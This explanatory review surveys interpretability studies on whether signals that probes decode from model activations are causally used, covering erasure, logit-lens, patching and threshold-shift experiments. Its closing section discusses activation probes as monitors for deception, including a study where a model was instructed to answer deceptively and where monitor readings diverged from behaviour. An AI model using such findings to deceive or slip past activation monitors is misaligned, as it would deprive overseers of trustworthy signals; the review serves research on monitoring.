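Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings such as "([{}])", where each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested and how far apart two brackets were. Erasing the depth signal did not affect accuracy in the harder versions of the task, and erasing a few distance directions barely affected it. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4.

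Although this readable information appears unused, the model probably does use it by a route that the first intervention left intact. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the inputs to the attention scores instead, they found that the depth and distance directions help determine where the head attends.

Erasing too few directions can be just as misleading. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks of 256 units to judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a context signal. For each property, they used linear regression to find the axis that best predicted it. These axes explained about 77 percent of the variance in motion and 76 percent in colour, but removing any one of them at every time step changed accuracy by less than 0.5 percent over ten networks with different random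 seeds.

Removing larger subspaces gave a very different result. Saha and colleagues trained a linear map to separate the activations into a motion part, a colour part and a remainder. Erasing a 15-dimensional motion part lowered accuracy on motion by about 39 percent and on colour by less than 4 percent, and erasing the colour part did the reverse. Random maps that stretched the activations by the same amount produced almost no separation, as did maps trained on shuffled targets.

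The networks therefore used motion and colour information, but didn't depend on the axis that best predicted each one. They may still have used those axes a little. If fifteen directions each supplied an equal share of the evidence, removing one would weaken the evidence by about 7 percent, which would change a left-or-right decision only when the evidence was nearly equal for both sides.

### Correct answers that a model does not give

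Several studies report that a language model's activations favour a correct answer when its output is wrong. They measure this internal signal in different ways, and only some test whether it can change the output.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models classification tasks preceded by either correctly or wrongly labelled examples. They read the model's answer at each layer with the logit lens, which needs no trained probe. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar with both kinds of examples up to about layer 13, then diverged. The table gives GPT-J's average accuracy over fourteen datasets after they zeroed different parts of the layers after layer 16.

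| Part removed | False examples | True examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Late attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Late MLPs | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Late layers entirely | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Late heads copied the false labels and outweighed the earlier signal. Removing five of these heads narrowed the accuracy gap between true and false examples by 38.9 percent on average, which shows that the early signal could determine the answer once the opposing one was gone. The effect varies between models, and removing the late heads of GPT-NeoX didn't help.

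Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, applied a trained probe to the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For each question, they sampled 30 answers from the model and picked the one the probe rated most likely correct. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some kinds of error, especially where the model showed no preference for the right answer. But choosing among finished answers doesn't change any activations, so it can't show whether the signal could have influenced the answer as the model wrote it.

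In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) defined a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. On about 1,700 questions, knowledge measured with a probe on the activations was an average of 40 percent higher (relative) than knowledge measured with the best scores from the output probabilities. The gap was 14 percent for Llama and 57 percent for Gemma. For 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

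In those cases, the researchers supplied the right answer themselves, and the probe read the model's activations for the question and answer together. Recognising a supplied answer is easier than producing it, so the result doesn't show that the answer was present and lost when the model began to write. Picking the top-rated sampled answer improved accuracy by 12 percent in relative terms, but this also involves selecting an existing answer rather than producing one.

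A probe may also predict a model's errors by detecting how hard a question is, which a probe on another model's activations could do equally well. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared probes on a model's own activations with probes on other models' activations, using questions where the models disagreed. Probes on the model's own activations did better on factual tasks but not in mathematics.

### A verdict lost to a constant

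In some cases, the supposedly hidden signal reaches the logits. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked language models whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, but the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "yes" every time.

*AUC* measures how well the probe and the model's own margin between "yes" and "no" ranked the conclusions. It is the probability that a random valid conclusion scores higher than a random invalid one, so 0.5 is chance.

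| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the probe | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| AUC of the model's own margin | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy of the model's answers | 50% | 85% |
| Accuracy after shifting the threshold | 81% | 94% |

If valid conclusions had a margin of 6 and invalid ones a margin of 4, the model would say "yes" to both, even though the margin distinguished them perfectly. Subtracting 5 from every margin would correct all the answers. Villuri and colleagues chose such a constant using logical structures other than the ones they tested, and subtracting it corrected most of the small model's errors. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The 8B model's main problem was instead that many of its written answers contained neither "yes" nor "no", which reading the margin directly avoided.

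The intervention, which didn't require access to the hidden layers, shows that the signal could determine the answer and that a constant was outweighing it. The same explanation may apply to the finding in *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) that models encode the direction of cause and effect but fail to express it in yes-or-no answers. This explanation can't account for the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because they compared rankings, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change a ranking.

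A better-founded worry about probing written answers is that wrong answers can be identified from the text alone. Villuri and colleagues found that, when models wrote their answers freely, ten visible features of the text predicted errors at least as well as probes did.

### Do failed interventions prove that a signal is unused?

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's written reasoning had led to a wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUC was 0.95, while the model's stated confidence was almost as high for wrong answers (4.55 out of 5) as for right ones (4.87). They tried to correct the errors in four ways, judged that all four had failed, and concluded that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

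The experiments don't support such a firm conclusion. Two of the four methods, choosing among several solutions and asking the model to try again, didn't change the activations. In a third, blending in activations from a correct solution at equal strength reduced the 3B model's accuracy to zero, so the patch evidently broke the model. Subtracting the error direction from the 7B model's activations raised accuracy from 33 to 47 percent in the same experiments. The 7B accuracies are all close to multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that the model was tested on about fifteen problems, so the gain may be only two answers. That is too small to establish an effect, but it isn't evidence against one.

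Even when a signal is removed cleanly and nothing changes, something else may have taken over its role. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. During the delay before a planned movement, neurons on both sides of the motor cortex are active in a pattern that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, the pattern quickly recovered, so this test alone would have made that side look dispensable. When they silenced both sides, the pattern didn't recover before the delay ended.

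### What a probe learns and what a removal destroys

A sufficiently expressive probe can fit noise even when the activations contain no information about the property it is trained to detect (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A linear probe on D activations can fit any two-way labelling of up to D + 1 examples, barring special coincidences among the examples. With 4,096 activations and 1,000 examples, perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore not evidence that the activations contain information about the property.

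Testing on new examples solves that problem, but the probe may still be detecting something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. Villuri and colleagues guarded against this by testing on logical structures absent from the probe's training data. They also tried to predict validity from the text alone, which gave an AUC of 0.76 using word overlap and 0.64 using a separate text-encoding model, compared with 0.96 for the probe.

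Erasing one property may also destroy others that correlate with it. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by restoring the erased label and retraining the output layer. Word accuracy recovered from 62 to 97 percent for part of speech, so the missing label could account for the damage. It recovered only to 74 percent for grammatical relations, so the removal had destroyed other information too.

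### The dispute over subspace patching

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) argues that patching a direction can combine a signal the network ignores with a route that is normally dormant.

For example, suppose unit 1 has an activation of +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but an outgoing weight of 0. Unit 2 has an outgoing weight of 2, but its activation is always 0. Neither unit ever affects the output. Now take a true statement and patch the direction that weights both units equally, using its value from a false statement:

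| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statement | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| False statement | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| True statement, unit 1 patched | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| True statement, unit 2 patched | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| True statement, shared direction patched | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The sum of the two activations is +1 on the true statement and −1 on the false one. The patch has to lower the sum by 2, which it does by lowering each activation by 1. Unit 2 then takes a value that no real input produces, and its large weight carries the change to the output. If everything else contributed +1 to the output, the patch would reverse the answer, although the network never uses either unit to judge statements.

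Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this notion of an illusion is too broad, because it includes explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the illusions reported in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches.

Researchers agree on the example's arithmetic but dispute how often real results depend on it. Liu and Chen's later tests suggest that this varies with the model and the search method. Patching each unit separately, as in the table, can give a useful warning, but it isn't decisive because a real mechanism may also need several units to change together.

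### Monitoring a model by its activations

Developers can use probes to watch for signs of deception or error while a model runs. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined how closely such a probe's reading is tied to the model's answer. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and applied a published truth probe to layer 20. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by alignment with the probe's weights and, separately, by how steeply the model's true-or-false margin changed with each feature. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

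They then removed equally large groups of features and counted how many answers changed:

| Features removed | Main experiment | Average of five runs | Held-out statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13–27% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| High for the probe only | 6% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The first group had an advantage because Tiwari and colleagues selected it partly for its estimated effect on the margin. The gap was also much narrower in the repeated runs than the highest figure suggests. But removing the probe-only features changed fewer answers than removing the shared ones, while shifting the probe's reading about five times as much (a relative shift of 0.24 against 0.05). A monitor's reading can therefore change a lot when the model's behaviour mostly stays the same, or barely change when the behaviour does.

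A probe can give a useful warning even if the signal it reads does not cause the answer, as long as the signal and the behaviour keep occurring together, which they may not do in new settings. Orgad and colleagues found that error probes trained on one task rarely outperformed a score computed from the logits when tested on a different kind of task. Anyone who relies on a probe should therefore test it on the kind of input it will monitor and check whether it adds information beyond the model's margin.

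To show that a signal the probe detects explains a particular answer, one has to change the signal on that input, see whether the answer changes, and compare the result with an equally large change in other directions. Even then, the signal may not mean what its label suggests. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 shared features from the model's activations on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and only 4 changed the other way. The features influenced the answers, but removing them pushed the model toward "false" without making it more accurate.
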